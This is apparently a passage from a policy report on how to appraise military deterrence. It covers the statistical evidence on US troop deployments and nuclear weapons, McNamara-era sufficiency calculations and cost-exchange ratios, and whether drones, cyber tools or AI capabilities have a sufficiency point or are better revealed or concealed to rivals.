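| Type of US force | Based in nearby countries | Based in the threatened country |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground (tanks, artillery) | Fewer serious disputes and fewer wars | Fewer serious disputes, some increase in minor ones |
| Light ground (infantry, airborne) | No clear effect | More disputes, mostly minor |
| Stand-alone air defense | Fewer disputes, mainly minor ones | Fewer minor disputes |
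| Fighter aircraft | Fewer minor disputes, more serious ones | No consistent effect |
| Aircraft carriers | No clear effect | Not measured |

Heavy ground forces had the largest reported effect. The yearly chance of a serious dispute was roughly half as high when about 100,000 of these troops were nearby, with distant units given less weight in the count. Frederick and colleagues put the baseline chance at about 3 percent, though their counts of disputes imply closer to 2 percent.

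Most serious disputes never become wars. If the risk of war fell in the same proportion, the chance of war for an average pair would drop from 0.17 percent a year to about 0.09. A $10 billion program with $5 trillion at stake would need a reduction of 0.2 points to break even, more than twice that drop. The risk between two hostile great powers is presumably well above the average, so the same proportional reduction would be worth more for them.

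Cold War Europe strongly influences the result. The United States kept a huge armored force in West Germany, and no war came, but West Germany also had American nuclear protection and a central place in American strategy that a statistical model captures poorly. The finding on light forces depends almost entirely on Japan, which hosted many of them and was a frequent target of Soviet and North Korean provocations. The authors describe their results as associations that cannot establish cause.

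The results for ships and aircraft may be weak because rivals take mobile forces less seriously. Washington can withdraw them in days, whereas an armored division is a commitment. Or the method may be at fault, since a carrier's position last year is a poor guide to where it is now. Which explanation is right matters for cheap drones, which are easier to move than tanks. If rivals do discount mobile forces, a drone force would have to deter through the damage it could do, because its presence would be weak evidence of American commitment.

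### Deployments during a crisis

Frederick and colleagues also studied what happened when the United States rushed forces toward a crisis. Of the 259 crises between states that they examined from 1946 to 2015, about two-thirds escalated to major clashes or war. The United States sent forces to support the threatened side in 21 of the 259. The researchers list seven of those 21, or a third, as having escalated, but in their summary they put the share at little more than a quarter.

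None of the four crises with American ground troops escalated, compared with one of nine with land-based aircraft and six of 17 with naval forces. All three groups escalated significantly less often than crises without such deployments. For full-scale war alone, the differences were not statistically significant. The deployments also did not help the threatened states get better terms, as these states achieved a satisfactory outcome about as often as those without American support.

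The perfect record for ground troops is fragile because it rests on only four crises. If troops made no difference, four crises drawn at random from the 259 would all stay below major violence about 1.6 percent of the time. If one of the four had escalated, the record would have been three out of four, and chance would produce a result at least that good about 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

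The four cases also differ in how much they can prove. Two were confrontations over Berlin. RAND's historical review concluded that American troop movements were not a major factor in Soviet decisions in 1958, but that reinforcements in 1961 helped persuade Moscow of American commitment. A third was a 2008 border clash between Djibouti and Eritrea, to which the United States sent a minimal force.

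The remaining case is the best documented. In October 1994 Saddam Hussein moved troops toward Kuwait, and the United States rapidly sent ground, air and naval forces. He backed down and formally recognized Kuwait's border, a humiliating reversal. Iraqi records and later interviews indicate that he thought his regime could survive air strikes but feared that ground troops could remove him from power. The deployment clearly affected his behavior, but it is less certain that it prevented an invasion, because his aims were limited and he had provoked the crisis to get sanctions lifted.

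American leaders may also have stayed out of the most volatile crises, which would make deployments look more effective than they are, or sent forces only when an adversary was hard to deter, which would have the opposite effect. With only 21 cases, no statistical correction can separate these two biases.

Forces that prevent wars may provoke smaller incidents. A RAND study linked American troops to fewer wars but more low-intensity conflict, a finding that a Cato Institute critic of overseas bases emphasized. In a later RAND study, *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia*, Watts, Rooney and colleagues examined hostile acts short of fighting, such as political subversion and economic coercion. They found that stationed forces had the most consistent link with deterrence, but that newly arrived forces could make the host country a target. Military exercises were less likely to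 deter and more likely to lead to escalation. An appraisal that counts only wars averted would leave out the harm from these incidents.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest deterrent to study, since the threatened loss is so large. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) estimated that the odds of war fell by a factor of about 2.7 million when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, and rose when only one did. Applied to the 0.17 percent yearly rate of war in RAND's sample, that reduction would mean one war per pair every 1.6 billion years. Yet India and Pakistan, both already nuclear-armed, fought a war at Kargil in 1999.

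Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis and found a computational error. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (2013) reported that the error had inflated the deterrent effect several million times. Their fuller study, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), used different methods and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war. Bell and Miller attributed the extra conflict to new nuclear powers widening their ambitions.

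A finding that nuclear pairs are "not significantly less likely" to go to war does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counted only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 yearly observations among them. At RAND's average rate of war, a group this size would be expected to have about two wars. Even if nuclear weapons gave no protection, it would have one or none about 43 percent of the time. The sample is too small to reveal even a large reduction.

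The comparison group is another problem. The nuclear pairs are compared with 513,622 observations of pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons, and most of those states have no reason to fight each other. Bailo and Goldsmith object that Botswana and Costa Rica count as much as India and Pakistan. Peace between distant states with little contact is thus used to estimate what nuclear rivals would have done without their weapons. Models that address this by allowing for lasting differences between pairs weaken the finding that nuclear weapons embolden their owners, and show a deterrent effect instead.

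Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to test the prediction that nuclear weapons increase conventional fighting. The method combines several other pairs of countries into an artificial pair whose earlier level of conflict resembles that of the pair under study. Researchers then compare the real and artificial pairs after the real one acquires nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith studied India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and only one of the three pairs fitted the prediction. This comparison is more relevant than one with half a million unrelated observations, but three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate.

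Historical testimony has not settled the matter either. During the Kargil war, India refrained from sending troops across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The political scientist Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly, another specialist, rejects that explanation and credits Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right.

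Nuclear weapons may also change the form of conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. If rivals move from open war to indirect conflict, a count of direct wars will overstate the benefit of the deterrent.

Other studies examine whether nuclear weapons give states more influence. *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (Gartzke and Jo, 2009) found that other countries were more likely to give diplomatic recognition to nuclear-capable states, and a later reproduction with the same data and code gave the same estimate. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behavior, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. This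 finding is about coercion, and a weapon that is useless for extracting concessions might still deter an invasion.

### How many years a test would need

Better methods cannot overcome the shortage of wars. Suppose researchers could assign a capability to countries at random and wanted to distinguish a yearly attack risk of 1 percent from one of 0.8 percent. The number of observation-years they would need in each group is approximately

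n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which would wrongly show a difference one time in 20 if none existed. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning the test would detect the real difference four times in five. With p0 at 0.01 and p1 at 0.008, n is about 35,000. The required sample grows rapidly as the effect shrinks.

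| Yearly risk without and with the capability | Observation-years needed in each group | Attacks expected in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 350 and 280 |
| 1% and 0.9% | 148,000 | 1,480 and 1,330 |

If 100 countries had the capability and 100 did not, the middle comparison would take 350 years. The weapons, the governments and their disputes would all have to stay roughly the same throughout.

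RAND's sample is close to the required total of 70,000, but that total assumes a war rate of 1 percent, and the rate in the sample was only 0.17 percent. Detecting a one-fifth reduction from that rate would take about 200,000 observations in each group, even if every observation were independent. In fact, one war can involve several states and last for years, so it fills many rows of the data but provides only one event's worth of information.

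Researchers need fewer observations if they study disputes, which are more common than wars. If disputes start at a rate of 3 percent a year, detecting a one-fifth reduction takes about 11,500 observations per group. But the result then describes skirmishes, and researchers have to guess how far it applies to invasions.

### Judgment, wargames and break-even figures

RAND's dispute data end in 2010 and the nuclear studies concern nuclear arsenals, so none of these estimates covers autonomous drones or AI models that break into networks. An analyst can use the estimates for older forces, but has to choose which forces are comparable. Cheap drones are easy to move, like ships and aircraft, and the evidence that those deter war is weak. Drones built to sink landing craft also resemble air defenses, because both make an attack harder to carry out, and the evidence that air defenses deter war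 is somewhat better.

Analysts can also split the risk into parts that experts can discuss. Suppose a rival seriously considers an attack in one year out of 20, and would go ahead one time in five. The yearly risk of attack is then 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. To bring it down to 0.8 percent, a drone force must lower the chance that the rival goes ahead from 20 to 16 percent, which means changing the decision in one of every 25 serious deliberations.

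Wargames and survey experiments can test the second part. Organizers could ask all players to make the rival's decision, with only some of them facing the drones. By the same formula, they would need about 1,440 decisions in each version to detect a fall from 20 to 16 percent. A game that occupies senior officials for several days cannot be repeated that often. A survey can reach enough people, but few respondents have ever made a comparable decision, and none will bear the consequences of their answers. Experiments on automated threats can test whether people find a threat believable, but not how often a rival will contemplate war.

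Expert estimates have to fill that gap, and they should be given as wide ranges. Frederick and colleagues note that leaders have repeatedly misjudged their adversaries' intentions, and advise starting from a statistical average and then adjusting for the specific case. Suppose one expert estimates the yearly risk of war at 0.5 percent and thinks the drones would reduce it by a tenth, while another estimates it at 2 percent and thinks they would reduce it by a quarter. With $5 trillion at stake, the deterrence is worth $2.5 billion a year by the first estimate and $25 billion by the second. Averaging the two would hide this disagreement, which determines whether a $10 billion program is worth buying.

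To break even, that program must reduce the yearly risk of war by 0.2 percentage points. That is 40 percent of the risk under the first expert's estimate of 0.5 percent, and 10 percent under the second's estimate of 2 percent. The RAND estimate has faults but offers a rough benchmark, since it linked 100,000 nearby heavy troops with a halving of serious disputes. A sponsor who puts the yearly risk at 0.5 percent would have to argue that the drones deter nearly as well as those troops.

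## How much deterrent capability is enough

American officials in the 1960s could not estimate p0 − p1 any better than analysts can today, but they still had to decide how many missiles to buy. They instead calculated the damage that American forces could do to the Soviet Union after absorbing a surprise attack. The calculation gave them a level of sufficiency, the point beyond which more capability adds little or no deterrence. It is less clear that drones, cyber tools or AI models have such a point.

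### Most effect or least cost

The method came from economists at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, Hitch and McKean (1960) examined how much a nation has to spend, what share should go to security, and how efficiently the military uses that share. To judge efficiency, they proposed that a planner either fix the budget and look for the most effect, or fix the effect and look for the lowest cost. A planner can't do both at once, because the cheapest choice is to buy nothing and the most effective is to buy everything.

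They also warned against ranking options by the ratio of effect to cost, because a ratio doesn't reflect scale. Suppose one program costs $10 million and prevents $50 million in expected losses, while another costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion. The second leaves the country $2 billion better off and the first only $40 million, even though the first has the better ratio, five to one against three to one.

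A partial objective can mislead in a similar way. *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions* (Hoag, 1967) describes a new bomb that does the work of two old ones but costs more than twice as much as one. It causes less destruction per dollar spent on bombs, but it also halves the number of flights, and the savings on aircraft are likely to be far larger than the extra cost of the bombs. An analyst who compares drones by price alone makes the same mistake if the cheaper drone needs more operators, ships or bases.

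### A requirement for destruction

Charles Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller in 1961 under the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara preferred to set the required effect and minimize the cost of achieving it, so his staff had to decide how much destruction would deter. In December 1964, he told President Johnson in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* that the United States needed "assured destruction," the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as viable societies even after a surprise attack on American forces. For the Soviet Union, he defined this as destroying about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. He later lowered the requirement to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

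His staff estimated the damage that different numbers of warheads would do. The figures below are for one-megaton warheads, a Soviet population of 240 million and little protection from fallout. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the added damage per 100 added warheads.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 warheads | Added industry per 100 warheads |
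|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 10% | 50% | 25 million | 50 points |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 21 million | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 11 million | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 6.5 million | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 3.8 million | 0.5 points |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 2.3 million | 0.25 points |

The curve flattens because each further warhead must go to a smaller city. The 100 largest Soviet cities held about 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industry. The next 100 added only about 6 percentage points of population and 9 of industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, planners would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Cities also don't move, so the target list is nearly constant and, as Leitenberg (2026) observes, it is not difficult to work out how many weapons are needed to attack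 the cities on it.

Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 220 warheads to kill 20 percent of the population and about 330 to kill 25 percent. McNamara's staff used 400 as a planning figure. Going from 400 to 800 would kill another 26 million people but raise the share of industry destroyed by only 3 percentage points.

McNamara cited diminishing returns when he turned down new weapons. He calculated that even after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of industry. Bombers could deliver about 600 more weapons, but these would add only 10 to 15 million deaths and one or two percentage points of industrial damage. He was therefore not convinced that assured destruction justified the Air Force's proposed new bomber, which would cost $8.9 to $11.5 billion. The following year, the armed services proposed $50.5 billion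 for strategic forces over fiscal 1967–71. McNamara recommended $27.3 billion and held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965).

A country that wants to deliver 400 warheads needs more than 400, because some will not be ready, some will be destroyed on the ground, some will malfunction and some will be shot down. The number it needs is the number it wants to deliver divided by the product of four rates: the shares of warheads that are ready, that survive an attack on the ground, that work and that get past defenses. If those rates were 90, 80, 80 and 90 percent, the country would need about 770 warheads.

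Once the effect was fixed, the staff could compare the costs of different ways to achieve it. The 1964 memorandum estimated the cost of four forces, each able on its own to attack about 150 cities containing a quarter of the Soviet Union's population and two-thirds of its industry.

| Force | Five-year cost, existing Soviet defenses | Five-year cost, improved Soviet defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman land-based missiles | $2.6 billion (540 launchers) | $4.5 billion (950 launchers) |
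| Polaris submarine missiles | $4.0 billion (640 missiles) | $6.2 billion (10 more submarines) |
| B-52 bombers with a new missile | $1.8 billion (160 aircraft) | $5.4 billion (500 aircraft) |
| Proposed new bomber | $6.0–7.2 billion (100 aircraft) | $16–18 billion (350 aircraft) |

The B-52 was the cheapest choice if Soviet defenses stayed as they were, partly because the country had already paid for the aircraft. If those defenses improved, Minuteman was cheaper. The new bomber was the most expensive in both cases.

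The curve gave McNamara a reason to stop buying missiles, but the number 1,000 did not come from it. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, as saying that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large." The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 missiles. In a 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 delivered would be enough. Losses could explain part of that gap, and some of the weapons were for attacking Soviet forces.

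### American costs and Soviet minds

The damage table estimates what American weapons would do to Soviet cities, but not how much damage Soviet leaders would risk. The 1964 memorandum says that the amount needed to deter could not be stated precisely, and that it only "seems reasonable" to assume the chosen level would be enough. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on the requirement, described it as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted.

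Officials therefore based the level on American costs, setting it roughly where further damage became expensive to inflict. They had no evidence that Soviet fear leveled off at the same point. A change in accounting may also have influenced the level. In 1965 the staff redefined Soviet industrial capacity, which lowered the estimated industrial damage at every size of attack. The required level of industrial destruction fell from two-thirds to half within a few years.

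Bundy thought the true threshold was far lower. He wrote in the late 1960s that real-world leaders would see the loss of one city to one hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history." Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, quote him in support of a tenfold cut. They also argue that McNamara's staff had underestimated the deaths, because the calculations seem to have left out much of the harm from fallout and economic collapse. They proposed that each side have 2,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, about half of which would survive a first strike.

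A planner could also argue for a higher threshold. The Soviet Union lost roughly 27 million people in the Second World War, and its government survived. Leaders who cared more about keeping power than about their population might fear losing their armed forces and command posts more than losing cities. A planner can't use the damage curve to choose between this view and Bundy's. If ten warheads are enough to deter, McNamara's 400 was 40 times as many as deterrence required.

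The method at least produced a stopping rule. Feiveson and colleagues contrast it with planning to destroy the enemy's weapons, which has no natural limit because the enemy can build more. The Navy argued that 232 Polaris missiles could destroy the Soviet Union, while the Strategic Air Command was listing 645 airfields that Soviet bombers might use. By the mid-1960s the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds.

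### Choosing between deterrence and defense

A government can also spend on reducing the damage it would suffer, through shelters, interceptors or attacks on enemy missiles. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, modeled this choice for two rivals. Each divides a fixed budget between attack (A) and defense (F). The damage each would suffer depends on the other's attack forces and its own defenses:

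D1 = f(A2, F1) and D2 = f(A1, F2)

Spending more on attack increases the damage a country can do in a war, and spending more on defense reduces the damage it suffers, both with diminishing returns. If country 1 moves money from attack to defense, it would suffer less in a war, but so would country 2, which makes country 1 less able to deter a war.

McGuire thought that switching to defense alone looked unattractive to both the United States and the Soviet Union. As an invented example, suppose both spend everything on attack and each could lose 120 million people. If one switches to defense, it could lose 100 million people but could threaten to kill only 40 million. A government that relies on its threat will refuse that trade. If both switched, each might face losses of 30 million, which both could prefer if that were still enough to deter.

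Uncertainty makes the switch harder. McGuire expected cautious planners on each side to underestimate the damage they could inflict and overestimate the damage they would suffer. As a result, he expected them to invest more in attack than they would with better information. He thought better defensive technology could lead both sides to a less destructive balance, but that larger budgets could cancel the improvement.

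That conclusion depends on whether defense is getting cheaper relative to attack. McGuire asserted that it was. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out that another contributor to the same conference had assumed the opposite, and that neither gave evidence. Demsetz thought the analysis should have been about the relative cost of attack and defense.

### The cost-exchange ratio

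McNamara's staff had made some estimates of that relative cost. In the early 1960s Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led a Pentagon study of every way to limit damage from a Soviet attack. He concluded that whatever the United States spent on limiting damage, the Soviets could spend less to overwhelm it by enlarging their attack (Kent 2008, *Thinking About America's Defense*).

The 1965 memorandum, for example, estimated that without new defenses, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. Providing fallout shelters for everyone would cost another $2.2 billion and save about 20 million of them, at around $110 per life in the prices of the time. Adding a missile defense of 47 cities and better bomber defenses would raise the cost of limiting damage to $35.7 billion over ten years and cut deaths to between 50 and 80 million. Each additional life saved would cost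 roughly $500 to $900.

Those figures were based on the assumption that the Soviets made no special effort to respond. If they built many more missiles and a missile defense of their own, 75 to 100 million people would die in a war even with a similar American program. The United States would have to spend another $11.7 billion to keep its ability to retaliate.

The same arithmetic applied to Soviet defenses. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, McNamara estimated that a very extensive Soviet missile defense would cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. The United States could keep its retaliation adequate with new submarine missiles and devices to help land-based missiles get through, which he estimated would cost about $3.4 billion over a similar period. The cost-exchange ratio was about 0.14, meaning that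 the United States could offset each dollar of Soviet defense with about 14 cents.

Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, made this comparison a condition for deploying missile defenses in 1985. Under what became known as the Nitze criteria, a defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin." The last condition meant that adding to the defense had to cost less than overcoming the addition would cost the attacker, because otherwise the attacker could keep building.

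A defense can be worth buying even when it costs far more than the attack it stops. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) gives the example of a $100 vest that stops a five-cent bullet. The cost ratio is 2,000 to one against the buyer, but anyone who values their life and expects to be shot at should buy the vest. The ratio is more useful for predicting whether a rival can afford to cancel a capability. The capability's worth to its owner depends on the losses it prevents.

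### Making a rival spend

Some advocates count the rival's spending as a benefit in itself. Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, had expected to defend this idea but found that it worked only in a pure contest, where every loss to one side is an equal gain to the other. In that case, a ruble diverted from one front helps on all the others. But real rivals share an interest in avoiding war, so it matters what the diverted money buys.

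In one of his examples, an enemy plans to buy 100 missiles at $1 each and expects 50 to survive an attack. A new American device would reduce the number of survivors to 25. The enemy can still have 50 survivors if it instead buys 50 fully protected missiles at $2.20 each, for $110. The device raises the enemy's costs by only $10, but it also halves the number of missiles available for a surprise attack, and that reduction is worth far more than $10 to the United States.

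Now suppose the enemy can also buy a flimsier missile for 53 cents, and a quarter of these would survive an attack. It would need 200 of them to have 50 survive, at a total cost of $106. The cost imposed is $6, about the same as before, but the force available for a surprise attack has doubled. If the flimsy missile cost 57 cents, the enemy would choose the protected kind again. Schelling concluded that a rival's costs do not indicate how much a country gained, or even whether it gained.

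Sometimes a threat usefully diverts a large share of an adversary's resources into defense. Schelling cites an estimate that up to a third of German military production went into air defense at the height of Allied bombing in the Second World War. The 1964 memorandum estimated that the Soviets were spending the equivalent of $6 to $8 billion a year, and using 500,000 people, to defend against bombers. Without a bomber threat, they might have spent the money on missiles. But even a small bomber force would have required most of those defenses, because the Soviets could not know which targets it would attack. A larger American fleet would therefore have added little to Soviet costs, and McNamara concluded that a few hundred aircraft were enough.

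The best-known claim of this kind, made by supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), is that the missile defense research program Reagan announced in 1983 drew the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford and so helped end the Cold War. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, tested the claim against Soviet archival documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). He found that Soviet officials took the program seriously but soon identified ways to avoid matching it. They concentrated on advanced missiles and antisatellite weapons that could defeat a missile defense, and some of these projects outlived the Soviet Union. By his account, SDI also complicated arms-control negotiations and did not discourage Soviet investment in ballistic missiles.

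Podvig provides strong evidence against the claim that SDI forced the Soviets into a ruinous arms race. His evidence also illustrates Schelling's warning, because much of what SDI led the Soviets to pursue was meant to keep American cities vulnerable. An appraisal that treated all Soviet spending in response to SDI as a benefit would have counted some of the harm as a benefit.

### Whether AI has a sufficiency point

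Nuclear sufficiency was possible because the potential damage leveled off as weapons were added, and because the Soviets could not cheaply reduce that damage by moving or shielding their cities. Many military capabilities fail one or both of these conditions. Hoag contrasts attacks on fixed targets, which bring diminishing returns, with battles between similar forces, in which an advantage in numbers can bring increasing returns.

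He bases the second case on a rule the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If every unit on each side can fire at every unit on the other, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 drones fight 100 equally good drones to the end, neither side has any left. If one side has 110 instead, it wins with about 46 remaining, the square root of 110² − 100². With 200, it wins with about 173 remaining.

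In this model, ten extra drones bring a clear victory, but only until the rival also buys ten. Neither side can say how many drones are enough, because the answer depends on how many the other side has. Real battles follow the model less neatly, and later analysts have modified it in many ways, but Hoag says the basic tendency has held up against past engagements.

Drones can fall into either category, depending on their job. A force meant to stop an invasion by sea has a limited set of targets. If an invasion would fail after losing 100 landing ships, and one drone in 20 disables a ship, the defender needs 2,000 drones. A second 2,000 would add little except insurance.

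The invader can move that point by adding guns and jammers. If only one drone in 40 then gets through, the defender needs 4,000. At $100,000 per drone, the extra 2,000 cost $200 million. If the invader paid $1 billion for the new protection, the defender spends 20 cents to offset each dollar and can afford to keep up. If the invader paid $50 million, the defender spends four dollars to offset each dollar. This ratio, which the Pentagon hoped would be favorable when it launched Replicator, depends on the cost of the rival's countermeasures as well as the price of the drone.

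Drones that fight other drones are closer to Lanchester's case, in which the division of a force matters as much as its size. Hoag describes a fleet that outnumbers its main rival by eight to five. If it is split evenly between two oceans and faces an equal threat in each, it is outnumbered five to four in both. A government that spreads its drones evenly across several regions could end up too weak to deter in any of them, and a uniform budget cut could be worse than giving up one region.

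**Cyber capability** against a given target soon reaches a point where more adds little, but it needs constant renewal. An attacker gains little from a tenth way into a power grid if the first nine work. Suppose each way in has a 50 percent chance of still working after a year, independently of the others. Five of them give a 97 percent chance that at least one will work. If the defender gets better at finding and fixing flaws, so that each has only a 20 percent chance, the attacker needs 16 to have the same chance overall. One thorough upgrade could also close all of them at once, however many the attacker has. A stockpile that was sufficient in January may therefore be insufficient by December, even if none of it has been used.

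A lead in frontier AI models, the most capable ones at a given time, is relative by definition, but a fixed level of capability may be enough for a particular task. Once a model can schedule all of an army's spare parts correctly, a better one adds little to that job. If a government instead relies on a one-year lead to deter a rival, the rival can erode the deterrent by catching up, without damaging any computers. The government must then pay for new progress each year to keep the same lead.

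Britain made a similar commitment before the First World War, when it announced that it would stay ahead of Germany in battleships at almost any cost. It hoped to persuade Germany not to compete, but Germany kept building for years. Hoag notes that an equal threat in the Pacific would have made Britain's choice harder, since it might have had to double its fleet or accept inferiority somewhere.

An appraisal should credit a relative advantage only for as long as it is likely to last. Suppose a government spends $30 billion on a model that lowers the yearly chance of attack by 0.2 percentage points, with $5 trillion at stake. The deterrence is worth $10 billion a year, so the effect must last three years for deterrence alone to cover the cost. If a rival cancels the advantage after 18 months, the government has received only $15 billion of deterrence, even if the original estimate of the effect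 was right.

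## Making an AI capability visible and credible to a rival

A rival has to know about a capability to be deterred by it, but some capabilities stop working once the rival knows about them. A new tank works just as well after the enemy has read about it, whereas a hidden route into the enemy's missile-control software may be useless within days of the enemy learning that it exists.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) call capabilities of the second kind clandestine. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it when an American general orders a strike. The Soviets could have announced the machine without making it less effective, but the owner of a clandestine capability has no such option. It deters no one if it keeps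 the capability secret. If it merely claims that it can find the rival's submarines, the rival may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, the rival can start making quieter submarines.

### When states conceal and when they reveal

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that disclosing a clandestine military capability can benefit its owner during a long peacetime competition, depending on whether the owner has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival can fix the weakness it exploits. Many scholars had assumed that states have little reason to disclose such capabilities. On International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that an owner can freely reveal a capability that it can replace and that the rival would need years to counter, but should hide a unique one that the rival could defeat with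 a quick repair.

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept the tracking secret because it had no comparable source of warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to fix the vulnerability quickly if they learned of it. A spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, revealed the secret to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to track the submarines and had concluded that Soviet industry would struggle to build truly quiet ones. Admirals began to discuss the tracking openly in Congress. A former official told the researchers that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

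Long considers the disclosure fairly effective, but this is one extended case, and American intentions are easier to document than Soviet reactions. He is more doubtful about revealing a capability during a crisis, because the rival can back down, repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the capability's owner has secured a lasting political gain in the meantime.

The appraisal formula gives a rule for the choice. Let L2 be the loss from an attack after the rival has learned of the capability and taken countermeasures. If the owner keeps the capability secret, the expected yearly loss is p0·L1, because the attack is as likely as before but less harmful. If the owner reveals it, the expected loss is p1·L2. Revealing is better when

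(p0 − p1)·L1 > p1·(L2 − L1)

The left side is the deterrent gain, and the right side is the military value lost.

In the earlier example, the capability was worth $5 billion a year in secret and $14 billion a year once revealed, provided the rival could not counter it. Suppose instead that the rival can eventually counter it completely once it is revealed, and that the secret would otherwise last ten years. Secrecy is worth $50 billion over the decade. Revealing the capability brings $14 billion a year until the rival finishes its countermeasures, so it is worth more than secrecy only if they take more than about 3.6 years. If the owner has other methods that would preserve $4 billion of the $5 billion in yearly military value, revealing is worth more as long as the countermeasures take more than one year. An owner who expects spies to expose the secret soon also has less to lose by revealing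 it.

An owner can sometimes show a rival what a weapon does while hiding how it does it, which avoids the choice between revealing the weapon and keeping it secret. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also distinguishes a weapon's effect from its technical data, and adds that forces seldom get enough realistic practice with weapons they keep completely secret. This lack of practice can offset some of the military value that secrecy protects.

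### What a rival can observe of AI

Outsiders can see much of what goes into AI and less of what comes out.

| What a rival can observe | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and their power supply | How much computing a country could use | Which models run there, and for whom |
| Chip production and purchases | How fast that computing can grow | How efficiently developers use it |
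| Public models | A minimum level of ability | How much better the unreleased models are |
| Military exercises | That some units can operate the systems | Whether they would work at scale or under jamming |

A rival that judges AI capability by buildings and chips is measuring output by inputs, as statisticians do for defense. It can't see a better training algorithm, a company's unreleased model, or whether officers trust an AI planning tool enough to follow its advice. These could matter more in a war than another data center.

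The owner can correct a rival's underestimate more easily than an overestimate, since one good demonstration proves that an ability exists. Proving that it does not exist is much harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability and that there are no capable systems it does not know about. The second task might require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country to rule out secret data centers.

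Governments also don't control most of what rivals learn. Companies publish results to attract customers, and when they sell access to a model, foreign competitors can use its answers to train cheaper models. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A company can therefore strengthen or weaken a national deterrent without meaning to.

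How much a government should reveal depends on the AI capability. It should usually hide a software flaw, because a rival can often patch it in days. It can more safely advertise a model that keeps finding new flaws, since patching one does not disable the model, although the news may prompt the rival to search its own systems. Drones are better suited to display, because a rival needs time to buy and install guns and jammers, but their radio frequencies and software weaknesses are worth hiding. Governments can also admit to an operation without explaining it. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026.

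### The HAWK disclosure

An episode in cryptography research in July 2026 showed how quickly a flaw can lose its value after disclosure, though nobody was trying to influence a rival and no one was using the affected system.

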